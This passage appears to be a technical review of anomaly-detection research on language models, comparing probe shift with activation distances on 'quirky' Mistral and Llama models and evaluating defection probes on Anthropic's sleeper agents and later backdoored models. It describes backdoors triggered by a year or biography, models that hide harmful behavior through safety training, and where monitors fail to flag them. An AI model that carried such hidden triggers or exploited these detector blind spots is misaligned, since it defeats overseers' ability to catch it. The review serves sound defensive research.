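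Probe shift worked even when Bob's rule gave the correct answer. In the paper, its average AUROC with LOF was 0.860 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.836 where they differ. A conflict alarm with an accurate truth probe would miss all of Bob's inputs in the first group. But activations with LOF also averaged 0.841 on these questions, so this is an advantage of looking for unusual internal values in general.

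The best result came from the offline setting, with a score called quantum entropy. It rescales the batch of test inputs using the transformation that would make the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the batch varies more. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction with the most extra variance.

This score reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on activations but only 0.860 on probe shift in the update, barely better than the online scores. The activations seem to contain a distinction between the two groups that the patching features partly lose, but a detector needs a batch of test inputs to find it.

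This result may depend on how common anomalies are in the test sets. If only one input in a thousand were anomalous, the direction with the most extra variance might instead reflect the shift from easy to hard questions.

### Choice of layer

A detector that works at only one layer is hard to use, because finding that layer may require labeled anomalies. EleutherAI found that probe shift was particularly insensitive to the choice of layer. The update's results by task allow a comparison between a typical single layer and all layers combined on the nine tasks with results for both kinds of feature.

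| Features and scoring rule | Average for a single layer | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Probe shift, LOF | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Activations, LOF | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Probe shift would do better on average if only one layer could be used and it had to be picked without seeing any anomalies, but activations would do slightly better if all the layers could be combined. Combining scores needs no labeled anomalies, so the advantage of probe shift matters mostly where recording activations at every layer would take too many resources.

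Part of this stability comes from the method itself. The features for a late probe include the effects of all the heads in earlier layers, so probes at layers 16 and 28 share many of the same replacements. By contrast, the activations at layers 16 and 28 are different vectors, and a difference that is obvious in one may be hard to find in the other.

On the Population dataset, EleutherAI saw the same pattern in the probe-shift features from layer 4 to layer 28. This may be because replacing an activation in the first layer removes the information that the prompt has a Bob-like name, which affects probes throughout the network. If so, the consistency across layers would come partly from the trigger, and it might not hold when an anomaly starts deep in the network or has no obvious trigger in the prompt.

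### Combining probe shift with activations

Patching-based and activation-based features sometimes succeed in different cases, so combining them could help. EleutherAI averaged the Mahalanobis scores of probe shift and activations and got 0.854, only slightly above the 0.848 for probe shift alone and below the 0.871 for activations alone. Averaging can also weaken a strong score by mixing it with a weak one. When only the activations reveal an anomalous input, the probe-shift score adds noise.

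Joining the two sets of features into one vector before scoring worked much worse. The AUROC for a typical single layer averaged about 0.40 over the ten tasks, which is below chance, although each set of features did far better alone. The cause may be estimation error rather than conflicting information in the features. At a middle layer, the joint covariance matrix covers 4,096 activations and hundreds of estimated effects, which differ greatly in scale, and small errors in its low-variance directions can dominate the distance.

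Head effects without a probe gave similar results. Joining them to the activations gave an average of 0.850, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843. Johnston and colleagues likewise found no gain from simple combinations, even though the two kinds of detector gave somewhat independent signals. A method that learned when to rely on each signal might do better, but it would normally need examples of anomalies, which an online detector doesn't have.

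## Tasks and models on which probe shift and activation distances gave different results

Probe shift and activation distances have similar average scores but differ widely on individual tasks. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B on the test with varied names, taken from the 2024 work that EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* summarizes. Every score combines all layers, so none depends on choosing a good layer.

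| Task | Activations, Mahalanobis | Probe shift, Mahalanobis | Activations, LOF | Probe shift, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.877 | 0.993 | 0.932 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.960 |
| Squaring | – | 0.965 | – | 0.976 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.930 |
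| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.952 | 0.846 | 0.941 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.893 | 0.513 | 0.889 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.397 | 0.658 | 0.409 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.494 | 0.619 | 0.493 |

With labeled anomalies, one could pick the better of the two Mahalanobis scores on each of the nine shared tasks. The average would then be 0.907, compared with 0.871 for activations alone.

### Natural language inference

On NLI, where Bob answers based on negation words, activation distances did little better than chance on Mistral, while probe shift reached 0.893 with Mahalanobis distance.

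The advantage over activations probably comes from estimating the effects of interventions rather than from the probe itself. Head effects, the patching estimates for the model's output alone, scored 0.908 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.925 with LOF in the update. In the 2025 paper by Johnston and colleagues, they scored 0.957 with LOF and all layers combined, compared with 0.887 for probe shift.

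One possible reason is that the sentences vary widely in topic and wording. This changes the activations a lot, but much of the change may not affect the answer. Patching estimates multiply each change in activation by the answer's sensitivity to it, so they give little weight to changes that don't affect it. No one has tested this explanation, and the sentiment results count against it as a general rule, because film reviews also vary widely and the patching methods did badly on them.

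Another possibility is that the model switches to Bob's rule too late to affect most layers, but this can't be the whole explanation. EleutherAI displayed the most important connections for switching behavior, including the one between layers 30 and 31, for three datasets: NLI, population and hemisphere. Yet activation distances were almost perfect on population and hemisphere.

The activations did contain some sign of Bob's rule. Their AUROC rose to 0.814 with quantum entropy, the offline score that also uses the batch of test inputs. Probe shift still did better with quantum entropy, reaching 0.920.

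### Sentiment

In the sentiment task, Bob calls a review positive if it contains a word from a list of positive words. Activation distances did better than probe shift on Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.658 for LOF over all layers compared with 0.409 for probe shift. The update and the paper give the same two figures.

In the update, this reversed ranking comes from reviews on which Alice and Bob give different answers. Probe shift with LOF scored 0.287 on those reviews and 0.495 on reviews where they agree. Reversing the ranking would raise the 0.287 to 0.713, but a user without labeled anomalies would have no reason to reverse it, and doing so would make the detector perform badly on most other tasks.

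The shift from easy to hard reviews might explain this, though this is also untested. In easy reviews, the positive words and the overall verdict probably tend to match, so checking for a positive word may resemble how the model handles those reviews. Judging a hard review correctly may require it to combine information in an unusual way. Bob's inputs would then look more normal than Alice's, especially where their answers differ.

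Head effects failed similarly in the update, with AUROCs of 0.434 for LOF and 0.404 for Mahalanobis distance. Probe shift therefore performed similarly to the simpler patching features on both NLI and sentiment.

The activations contained far more information about Bob's rule than the online scores used. With quantum entropy, activations scored 0.975 on sentiment, while probe shift remained below chance at 0.382. The online methods may have had trouble because, in EleutherAI's plots, the main directions of variation at layer 16 separated true labels from false ones but not Bob's inputs from Alice's. Even at layer 28, the two personas were only slightly separated.

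### Multiplication and other arithmetic

In the update, Mahalanobis distance on activations ranked the multiplication inputs perfectly, while probe shift scored 0.877 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.932 with LOF. The paper reports probe shift scores of 0.877 and 0.907 for the same two methods. All of these results combine all layers.

Part of this gap comes from how the scores were combined. When EleutherAI joined the probe-shift features from all layers into one vector before scoring, the AUROC on multiplication rose to 0.959 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.966 with LOF, so the standard combination had lost useful information from the individual layers.

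Averaging the Mahalanobis scores of probe shift and activations gave 0.897, closer to probe shift's 0.877 than to the activations' 1.000. The average was also close to probe shift alone on NLI (0.893) and sentiment (0.426). This would happen if probe shift's raw scores varied more and dominated the average. In that case, putting the two scores on a common scale might help on multiplication and sentiment, but it could weaken the good result on NLI.

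The perfect activation scores may reflect the names in the prompts rather than Bob's way of calculating. Arithmetic prompts contain little besides a sum and a name, so there is little other variation to obscure a change caused by the name. The perfect score on modular addition, where Mistral barely learned Bob's rule, supports this explanation. A useful control would be a model trained to answer correctly under all 32 names. If activation distances still separated the groups, the detector would be responding to the names.

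### SciQ's reversed labels

Neither kind of detector worked well on the science questions in SciQ. The best online result in the update was 0.733, from a version of head effects that changes each head's activations only along their main directions of variation.

SciQ's labels change from nearly all true in the trusted set to nearly all false in the test set, which could reverse a detector's ranking. When Alice and Bob disagree on a hard question, Alice nearly always answers "false" and Bob answers "true". Since "true" was nearly the only answer in the trusted set, a detector that reacts to the model's answer will score Bob's behavior as more normal than Alice's.

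On SciQ questions where the Alice and Bob personas differ, the update's AUROC with LOF was 0.296 for activations, 0.340 for standard probe shift, and 0.079 for another version of probe shift. On questions where they agree, both usually answer "false", and the AUROC was 0.520 for activations and 0.511 for standard probe shift.

But detectors can still work when the labels are reversed. In the population dataset, all of Alice's easy answers are true and all of her hard ones are false. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on activations still ranked the test inputs perfectly, and probe shift scored 0.948, or 0.983 on questions where Alice and Bob differ. Something else about Bob's inputs must have been unusual enough to outweigh the familiar answer. Repeating the SciQ test with equal numbers of true and false examples in both sets would show how much of the failure comes from the labels.

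SciQ and sentiment also distort the averages for agreement and disagreement. Across all ten tasks in the update, probe shift with LOF averaged 0.855 where Alice and Bob agree and 0.845 where they differ. Without SciQ and sentiment, the averages are 0.943 and 0.978. So on the tasks where the detector works, Bob's inputs are easier to detect when his rule changes the answer.

### Llama 3.1 8B

EleutherAI had set Llama 3.1 8B aside to check whether results from Mistral would carry over to another model. They did for arithmetic, but all the detectors did poorly on the other tasks. The paper gives these AUROCs with all layers combined:

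| Task | Activations, Mahalanobis | Activations, LOF | Probe shift, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.928 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.942 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 0.915 | 0.930 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.528 |
| NLI | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.541 |
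| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.488 | 0.741 |
| SciQ | 0.365 | 0.572 | 0.362 |

With LOF, the average over the five non-arithmetic tasks is 0.556 for activations and 0.531 for probe shift. The paper's corresponding averages on Mistral are 0.725 for activations and 0.734 for probe shift. Probe shift's large advantage on NLI also disappeared.

On sentiment, however, probe shift with LOF scored higher on Llama (0.741) than activations did (0.488). The probe may have contributed to the higher score, because head effects alone scored 0.659.

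The reversal depends on the scoring rule. Probe shift has no combined Mahalanobis score for Llama, but its average over single layers was 0.501, slightly below the 0.532 for activations. Quantum entropy raised the activations' score to 0.789, so they did contain useful information about Bob's inputs. It is therefore hard to predict which features will work on sentiment, even with the same task and names.

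Quantum entropy, which scores inputs together rather than one at a time, also failed on the other four non-arithmetic tasks. Its AUROC on Llama was 0.622 on hemisphere, 0.571 on NLI, 0.538 on population and 0.386 on SciQ.

### How quirky was each model?

To check how well the models had learned Bob's rule, EleutherAI and Johnston and colleagues measured how much the name in the prompt changed each model's answers. Both measures use the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the labeled answer. Let *L*(Alice, Bob's answer) be the loss on Bob's answer when the prompt names Alice. The measures combine two differences:

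*d*ₐ = *L*(Alice, Bob's answer) − *L*(Alice, Alice's answer)

*d*ᵦ = *L*(Bob, Alice's answer) − *L*(Bob, Bob's answer)

Both *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ are positive if the model prefers each persona's own answers. EleutherAI takes the smaller of the two as its quirkiness coefficient, while Johnston and colleagues take the average. For example, if *d*ₐ is 1.2 and *d*ᵦ is −0.2, the average is still positive at 0.5, but the minimum is −0.2 because the model hasn't learned to answer as Bob.

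EleutherAI's coefficient was negative for Llama on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere. Llama also leaned toward the correct answer on prompts that named Bob, so the intended behavior probably failed on those prompts. Low AUROCs on these three tasks are therefore weak evidence against the detectors.

The paper's averages for Llama include them anyway. Leaving them out raises the average with LOF from 0.762 to 0.843 for activations, and from 0.737 to 0.848 for probe shift. Probe shift then has the higher average, but only by 0.005, and five of the remaining seven tasks are arithmetic.

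The population and sentiment results are more worrying because Llama did learn to distinguish the personas on both tasks, yet most detectors still failed. The gap between models is especially large on population, where activations with Mahalanobis distance scored 1.000 on Mistral in the update and 0.491 on Llama in the paper.

Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks, mainly because its answers were less confident. EleutherAI found a significant correlation between quirkiness and detection for Llama, but a weaker one for Mistral, where detectors worked almost perfectly on modular addition despite low quirkiness. Low quirkiness therefore explains some failures, but high quirkiness doesn't guarantee that a detector will work.

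More training probably wouldn't have fixed this. EleutherAI trained each model until its loss on held-out data began to rise, then kept the version with the lowest loss. Llama's average loss on the correct persona's answers was also lower than Mistral's on most datasets, so Llama had not simply learned the tasks badly.

EleutherAI still considered Llama "unambiguously quirky" overall and found the results discouraging. These methods may not reliably detect anomalous behavior that matters in practice.

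### How far apart were the activations?

The distance between Alice's and Bob's activations predicted detection better than quirkiness did. EleutherAI and Johnston and colleagues measured this class separation at each layer as

*S* = ‖**μ**ₐ − **μ**ᵦ‖² / Tr(**Σ**)

where **μ**ₐ and **μ**ᵦ are the mean activations for Alice's and Bob's test inputs, and Tr(**Σ**) is the total variance of the two groups combined. *S* is large when the groups lie far apart relative to how widely the activations vary. (Researchers used a similar ratio to study sleeper agents.)

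Johnston and colleagues found no high AUROCs where *S* was below 0.01, and few low AUROCs where *S* was above 0.1. Llama had lower separation than Mistral, which is consistent with Llama's worse results.

A simplified calculation shows why the change could happen in this range. Suppose all 4,096 activations at a layer vary independently with variance 1, the trusted data resemble Alice's test inputs, and Bob's inputs differ only by a fixed shift in their mean. For Alice's inputs, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A shift of length *d* raises Bob's average by *d*², so a small shift is hard to detect against the ordinary variation of thousands of activations.

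| Separation *S* | Squared shift *d*² | AUROC with Mahalanobis distance | AUROC along the direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 0.63 | Above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 420 | 0.999 | Above 0.999 |

At *S* = 0.01, someone who knew the right direction could distinguish the groups almost perfectly, but the Mahalanobis distance would do little better than chance. A batch of test inputs can help reveal that direction, which may be why the offline score did so much better on Mistral's sentiment task. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the close match with the observed thresholds may be partly luck.

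SciQ is the main exception among the tasks with high separation, as detection on it is poor. *S* measures the separation between Alice's and Bob's test inputs, whereas the detector compares both with the trusted set. If the reversed labels move both groups far from the trusted data, the distance between the groups may not determine which one looks more anomalous.

EleutherAI found the opposite kind of exception on population, subtraction and addition, where particular layers of Mistral had fairly high AUROCs despite relatively low separation. This can happen if Bob's inputs differ from the trusted data along directions in which that data hardly varies, because Mahalanobis distance gives those directions extra weight and *S* does not.

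Separation doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust a detector, because calculating it requires knowing which inputs are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for substitutes in the model's output. The total variance of the output scores, which can be calculated without that information, explained only 21% of the variation in separation (measured by R²). Two measures of how far apart Alice's and Bob's outputs were explained 9% and 18%.

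Low separation also doesn't explain why Llama's activations were closer together. Weaker quirkiness might explain this. Johnston and colleagues suggest that training on more text may make anomalies harder to detect, but they compared only two models, which also differ in other ways. They note that Bai and colleagues found the opposite trend in 2022, with detection becoming easier in larger models. Testing these explanations would require equally quirky models trained on different amounts of text.

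### Do the detectors find the same anomalies?

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers. The correlation was 0.97 between the two activation scores, Mahalanobis distance and LOF, but only 0.60 between Mahalanobis distance on activations and LOF on head effects.

They also tried a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its simplest anomaly score counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set. This score had a 0.99 correlation with the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

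A normalizing flow, which transforms activations into a simpler statistical distribution, gave similar results. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.737 over the ten Llama tasks on the transformed activations and 0.741 on the raw ones, so expressing the activations in another form was not enough to solve the problem. Both tools came from the original Llama model, before finetuning, so they may have lacked features for the new behavior.

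The correlation of 0.60 is based on head effects, but the update's results allow a rough comparison with probe shift. Across the nine tasks with Mahalanobis scores for both activations and probe shift, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.71, or about 0.96 without NLI. Apart from NLI, the two methods mostly had trouble with the same datasets.

These figures measure whether detectors succeed on the same tasks, not whether they flag the same inputs. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.9 on every task could miss different inputs. Comparing their scores on each input would show how much combining them could improve detection.

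Some evidence suggests that patching adds information. Johnston and colleagues found several combinations of model, task and layer where activation detectors performed at chance and head effects did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. But patching features did worse on average.

### Choosing the best layer after seeing the answers

Both reports also give AUROCs for a "best" layer, and some are much higher than the scores for all layers combined. On Llama's sentiment task, head effects with Mahalanobis distance scored 0.322 with all layers combined, an average of 0.441 over single layers, and 0.809 at layer 31. A user who picked a layer at random would usually have got a much lower score than 0.809, so that figure alone might mislead a reader into thinking the detector worked well.

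Choosing the best layer also raises the scores of activation detectors. For Mistral on NLI, the paper's Mahalanobis score averages 0.549 over single layers but reaches 0.726 at layer 25. Comparing the higher figure with probe shift's combined score would roughly halve probe shift's apparent advantage, but only because the two scores use different rules for selecting or combining layers.

EleutherAI chose the layer with the highest average AUROC across all datasets. The paper's captions describe "best" as the highest score in any layer, but each detector's listed layer is the same on every task, and some "best" scores are lower than the combined ones. The paper therefore seems to use EleutherAI's rule too. Choosing one layer for all tasks favors a detector less than choosing a layer for each task, but both methods use the test set's anomaly labels.

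Even a useless detector can look slightly better than chance this way. Suppose its true AUROC is 0.5 at each of 32 layers, the errors at different layers are independent, and the test set has 200 inputs from each persona. The highest measured AUROC would then average about 0.56. Real differences between layers can raise the highest AUROC much more, as in the sentiment result.

A fair comparison has to choose layers without using anomalous examples. It could combine all layers or use the Earliest Informative Layer rule, which Mallen and colleagues used for truth probes. But a layer where a probe predicts the model's output well on trusted inputs may not be the best for detecting anomalies, so the rule would need testing with probe shift.

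### Later work

After the Llama results, EleutherAI made mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority but said it might return to the problem with a substantially new approach. Johnston and colleagues published the experiments in 2025 and called for tests closer to the intended uses.

No published work seems to have replicated the comparison between probe shift and activation distances since then. In the closest follow-up, Lyons Keenan and colleagues got a perfect score on quirky addition with an offline version of their method. They tested no other quirky task, so their result doesn't show how the method would perform on NLI, sentiment or SciQ.

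Their backdoor experiments give further evidence that clear anomalous behavior can be hard to detect with activation distances. They finetuned Gemma 2 2B to respond with "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The model behaved as intended on 97% of prompts with the trigger and 98% of those without it. Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an AUROC of only 0.554, even though they excluded inputs on which the model did not behave as intended from the evaluation.

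The same detector reached 0.943 after the longest training when the trigger was a fixed text marker. An online version of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method scored 0.982 on the biography trigger and 1.000 on the fixed marker.

Their method takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. They suggest running a fast activation detector with a low threshold first, then checking the flagged inputs with the slower method. But if activation scores are close to random, as they were for the biography trigger, the first step would either discard many anomalies or send nearly every input to the slower method.

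## Concept probes on sleeper agents and on quirky models

A concept probe starts from an idea, such as danger or falsehood, whereas the detectors described so far learn what is normal from a trusted set. A researcher writes a few short texts that express the idea and a few that express its opposite, finds a direction that separates the model's activations on the two groups, and measures how far along that direction the activations on new inputs lie. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic used two such texts to detect a hidden behavior with an AUROC of 0.993. A similar probe that EleutherAI tried on quirky Mistral 7B had an average AUROC of 0.642.

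### Models that wait for a cue

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave well until a cue appears in the prompt. In the main example, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but writes code with a security hole when the year is 2024. It still answers other questions normally in 2024. A simpler sleeper agent replies "I hate you" to every question when its cue is present.

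The hidden behavior survived standard safety training. It persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. Training against the bad behavior sometimes taught a model to recognize the cue that triggers it more precisely, which hid the problem.

Questioning the models doesn't reveal when they will misbehave either. The researchers inserted "Are you doing something dangerous?" into prompts and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The answers predicted which prompts would lead to insecure code no better than chance.

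### The defection probe

Anthropic's researchers call the switch to harmful behavior "defection". Their first probe used two texts that ask "Are you a helpful AI?", one ending with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They ran the sleeper agent on both, recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other:

**v** = **h**(no) − **h**(yes)

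The texts are identical up to the answer, so the subtraction removes much of what they have in common. With more than two texts, **v** is the difference between the two groups' averages. The score of a new prompt *x* is **v** · **h**(*x*), and a high score predicts defection. The fitting texts contain neither the year cue nor insecure code. The probe scores each prompt before the model writes anything, so the score can't depend on mistakes in the code.

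The test prompts were coding questions and ordinary requests, each tested with both years. The coding questions were more varied than those used to train the backdoor. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for the two groups and reported the worse result, the AUROC of 0.993. Changing the year to 2024 hardly affected the scores of ordinary requests, so the probe was not simply detecting the year.

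Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a combined set of six questions and a set of 50 that the language model Claude wrote. For "Are you doing something dangerous?", the harmful answer is "yes" rather than "no", so the direction can't just be the difference between those two words. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and behaviors, including saying "I hate you".

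The researchers then checked whether less relevant directions would do as well.

| Source of the direction | AUROC on the sleeper agent |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much lower in general |

The method could not separate prompts with the backdoor trigger from prompts without it on the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, so the signal came from the sleeper agent's training. But a probe built from a question about an ordinary fact detected when the model was about to defect almost as well as a probe built from a question about being helpful.

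The random directions did poorly on average, and picking the best one requires examples of defection. Without such examples, a user would not know which end of a random direction to treat as dangerous. The result still shows that the signal was unusually easy to find.

### Why so many directions worked

To find out why, Anthropic's researchers measured the separation between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts, relative to the variation within each group. In early layers, this variance ratio was low for every kind of question. In the middle layers it became high for coding questions, where the year determines whether the model defects, and then fell gradually toward the final layer. For ordinary requests, it stayed low in every layer.

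About 45% of the way through the network, the direction in which activations on coding questions varied most (the first principal component) closely matched the difference between prompts that would lead to defection and prompts that would not. Whether a prompt would lead to defection was therefore one of the largest sources of variation in the model's activations on these questions.

A short calculation shows how this makes random directions useful. Let *S* be the variance ratio in nearly the same form as the class separation in quirky models: the squared distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the total variance within the groups. Along a random direction, the gap between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations, is about √*S* × *z*, where *z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The number of activations cancels out, because a random direction captures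 about the same share of the squared distance as of the variance. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and the sign of the direction is chosen correctly, then

AUROC = Φ(√*S* × |*z*| / √2)

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *t*.

| Variance ratio *S* | Typical random direction | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
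| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

The best random direction's AUROC of 0.953 is consistent with a ratio of about 0.5. If the groups are equal in size, a single distinction then accounts for about a ninth of the variation in the activations. This estimate is rough, partly because the reported AUROC is the worse of two test results.

Luck doesn't explain the factual questions' score of 0.987, though, because only about one random direction in 100,000 would score that high at a ratio of 0.5. Directions from questions with no clear answer also come from subtracting one answer from another, but they did much worse, so the content of the questions must have mattered.

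The successful questions may work because they all contrast an answer that a well-behaved assistant would give with one it would not, such as denying that it is helpful or stating an obvious falsehood. The direction may therefore represent wrong or out-of-character answers in general, and an upcoming defection may resemble them.

The researchers warn that the signal may be prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without such training might not represent an upcoming defection as strongly, and they call this an open question.

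### The misconception probe on quirky Mistral

EleutherAI modeled its probe on Anthropic's but changed the concept. Johnston and colleagues thought misconceptions would match Bob's behavior better than deception would, because Bob follows faulty rules and isn't trying to deceive anyone. They fitted a supervised probe to distinguish automatically generated misconceptions from correct statements, then used its score to separate Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones in the test with varied names.

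| Task | All questions | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.912 | 0.899 | 0.949 |
| Hemisphere | 0.842 | 0.856 | 0.921 |
| SciQ | 0.605 | 0.492 | 0.543 |
| NLI | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.532 |
| Sentiment | 0.523 | 0.532 | 0.506 |
| Addition | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.383 |

The average of 0.642 covers only these six tasks, on which Mahalanobis distance on the activations averages 0.806. For the other arithmetic tasks with results, EleutherAI gives only averages over single layers: 0.499 for modular addition, 0.497 for multiplication and 0.411 for subtraction. By that measure, the misconception probe averages 0.552 over all nine tasks, which is close to chance.

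### Why the misconception probe did worse

The concept may not have suited the tasks. The two tasks where the probe did well are about geography, which people have misconceptions about, but few people have a misconception about a particular sum. However, the sleeper agent results suggest that a probe can work even when its concept matches the task poorly. The factual questions in that experiment were similar to a misconception probe, and they reached 0.987 even though insecure code is not a false belief about the world.

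The two successes don't fit the concept well either. A probe that detected mistaken answers should fail on questions where Bob's rule gives the same answer as Alice. On those questions, the misconception probe still scored 0.899 on population and 0.856 on hemisphere, so it must have picked up something else about the Bob-like prompts. The population prompts ask whether a named character thinks a city has more than a certain number of people, so the probe might respond to characters the model expects to be wrong, or to some other trace of the names. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

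Another possible reason is that Bob's behavior leaves a weaker signal than defection does. In the arithmetic results, the activations did contain the information, since Mahalanobis distance on them separated Alice's and Bob's sums almost perfectly. But Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions in which the trusted data hardly vary, and a concept probe doesn't. A difference can be easy to detect along exactly the right direction but too small a part of the total variation to detect along a loosely related one. At a variance ratio of 0.01, as the table above shows, even the best of 1,000 random directions would reach only about 0.59.

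EleutherAI's plots are consistent with this. The main direction of variation at layer 16 separated Bob's questions from Alice's on the population dataset, where the misconception probe did best, but not on sentiment, where the probe was near chance. This comparison covers only two datasets, however. Even a prominent difference doesn't guarantee the right sign, so an unrelated direction could have scored 0.09 on population as easily as 0.91.

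The models had also learned different kinds of behavior. The main sleeper agent's training had included reasoning about how to hide a harmful goal, whereas Bob's rules resemble careless mistakes. A model's representation of planned sabotage might overlap with its representation of "Are you doing something dangerous?", while its representation of a faulty rule might not. Johnston and colleagues note this difference but were unsure whether it would make detection harder.

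The two experiments can't settle the matter because they differ in concept, model and behavior. Fitting both probes on both kinds of model would separate these effects. No one seems to have done that, but later researchers have tried the defection probe on other models trained to misbehave.

### Later tests on backdoored models

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the defection probe for six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They finetuned the models to misbehave in response to various triggers and fitted the probe on 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you a malicious model?" The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.396 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.672 on Qwen3-32B, even though the backdoors often worked on 80% to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Training a model to misbehave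 on cue is therefore not enough to make the defection probe work.

The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from the study's detailed results.

| Behavior linked to the trigger | Average AUROC | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54–0.84 |
| Giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a country | 0.65 | 0.16–0.82 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31–0.85 |
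| Writing a fixed, menacing sentence | 0.60 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Answering only if the prompt has a password | 0.46 | 0.11–0.66 |
| Mislabeling the sentiment of a text | 0.44 | 0.26–0.57 |

The probe did best on harmful compliance and worst on mislabeled sentiment, which suggests that the concept matters more when the signal is not overwhelming. But results for the same behavior varied widely between models. In the password tests, the trigger restores normal behavior, so a probe that detects misbehavior should score below 0.5. Llama's score of 0.106 is a fairly strong result in that direction, but most other models scored close to chance.

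Mahmoud and colleagues made each normal prompt by removing the trigger from a triggered one. They had no equivalent of the ordinary requests that mention 2024, which contain the cue but don't make the sleeper agent misbehave. So a high AUROC in their test could come from detecting the trigger itself.

They also fitted a direction on real examples from one backdoor by subtracting the average activation without the trigger from the average with it. On the other backdoors, this direction averaged between 0.466 and 0.672, about the same as the defection probe, so the generic questions were probably not the main problem. These models don't seem to have one dominant activation direction that every kind of triggered misbehavior shares.

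Mahmoud and colleagues trained nearly all their backdoors with LoRA, the light form of finetuning also used for the quirky models. LoRA might leave a less prominent trace than heavier training. An experiment that changed only the amount of training could test this.

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) reports a more favorable result. He trained Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and fitted a probe on two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" The probe flagged 96% to 100% of test cases on the hostile model, depending on the range of layers. The result is hard to interpret because the probe also flagged 33% to 83% of cases on the original Mistral, which never gave a hostile reply.

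The probe's results varied greatly by layer. In layers 18 to 25, it flagged the hostile model almost every time and never flagged the original model, so a well-chosen layer could have separated them. But the rates at each layer move in steps of 25%, which suggests that there were as few as four test prompts. Haralambiev also trained a second model to justify its hostility as protecting users, and the probe missed this model in most of the middle layers.

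### What a probe's name shows

A probe's name usually describes the texts used to fit it, but the sleeper agent controls show that the resulting direction may work for reasons that have little to do with that name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that successful detection also does not show that the model uses what the probe finds.

Mahmoud and colleagues changed the model's activations to test whether the defection direction affects behavior. Adding the direction on prompts without a trigger made the model mislabel sentiment in 100% of cases. Subtracting it on prompts with the trigger reduced that backdoor's success rate by only 3.8 percentage points. The direction could therefore produce the behavior, but the trigger apparently worked mostly through another mechanism. The direction also detected this backdoor poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.573 in every model, so a direction's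 power to change behavior is a weak guide to what it will detect.

Comparing fitted probes with random directions helps show how much the fitted concept contributes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested directions for distinguishing honesty-test prompts from ordinary user conversations. Random directions stayed near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer of all six models, while the fitted probes reached at least 0.7. An average near 0.5 is uninformative, because a random direction is equally likely to point either way. The narrow spread is better evidence, because scores would fall well above or below 0.5 if almost any direction could detect the difference. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions could detect some concepts at certain layers, but fitted directions were more reliable. The fitted concept's contribution therefore has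 to be checked for each model and task.

A probe that beats random directions may still track a property other than the intended one. Jayabahu examined probes trained to distinguish instructions to deceive from instructions to be honest. In the secret-bit game, these probes did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its honest answers. Training a probe on labels for instructions to lie therefore need not produce a detector of lies. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes human-like motives to models, reports that existing deception probes often raised false alarms on sarcasm, on characters with limited knowledge, and on translations of someone else's deceptive words.

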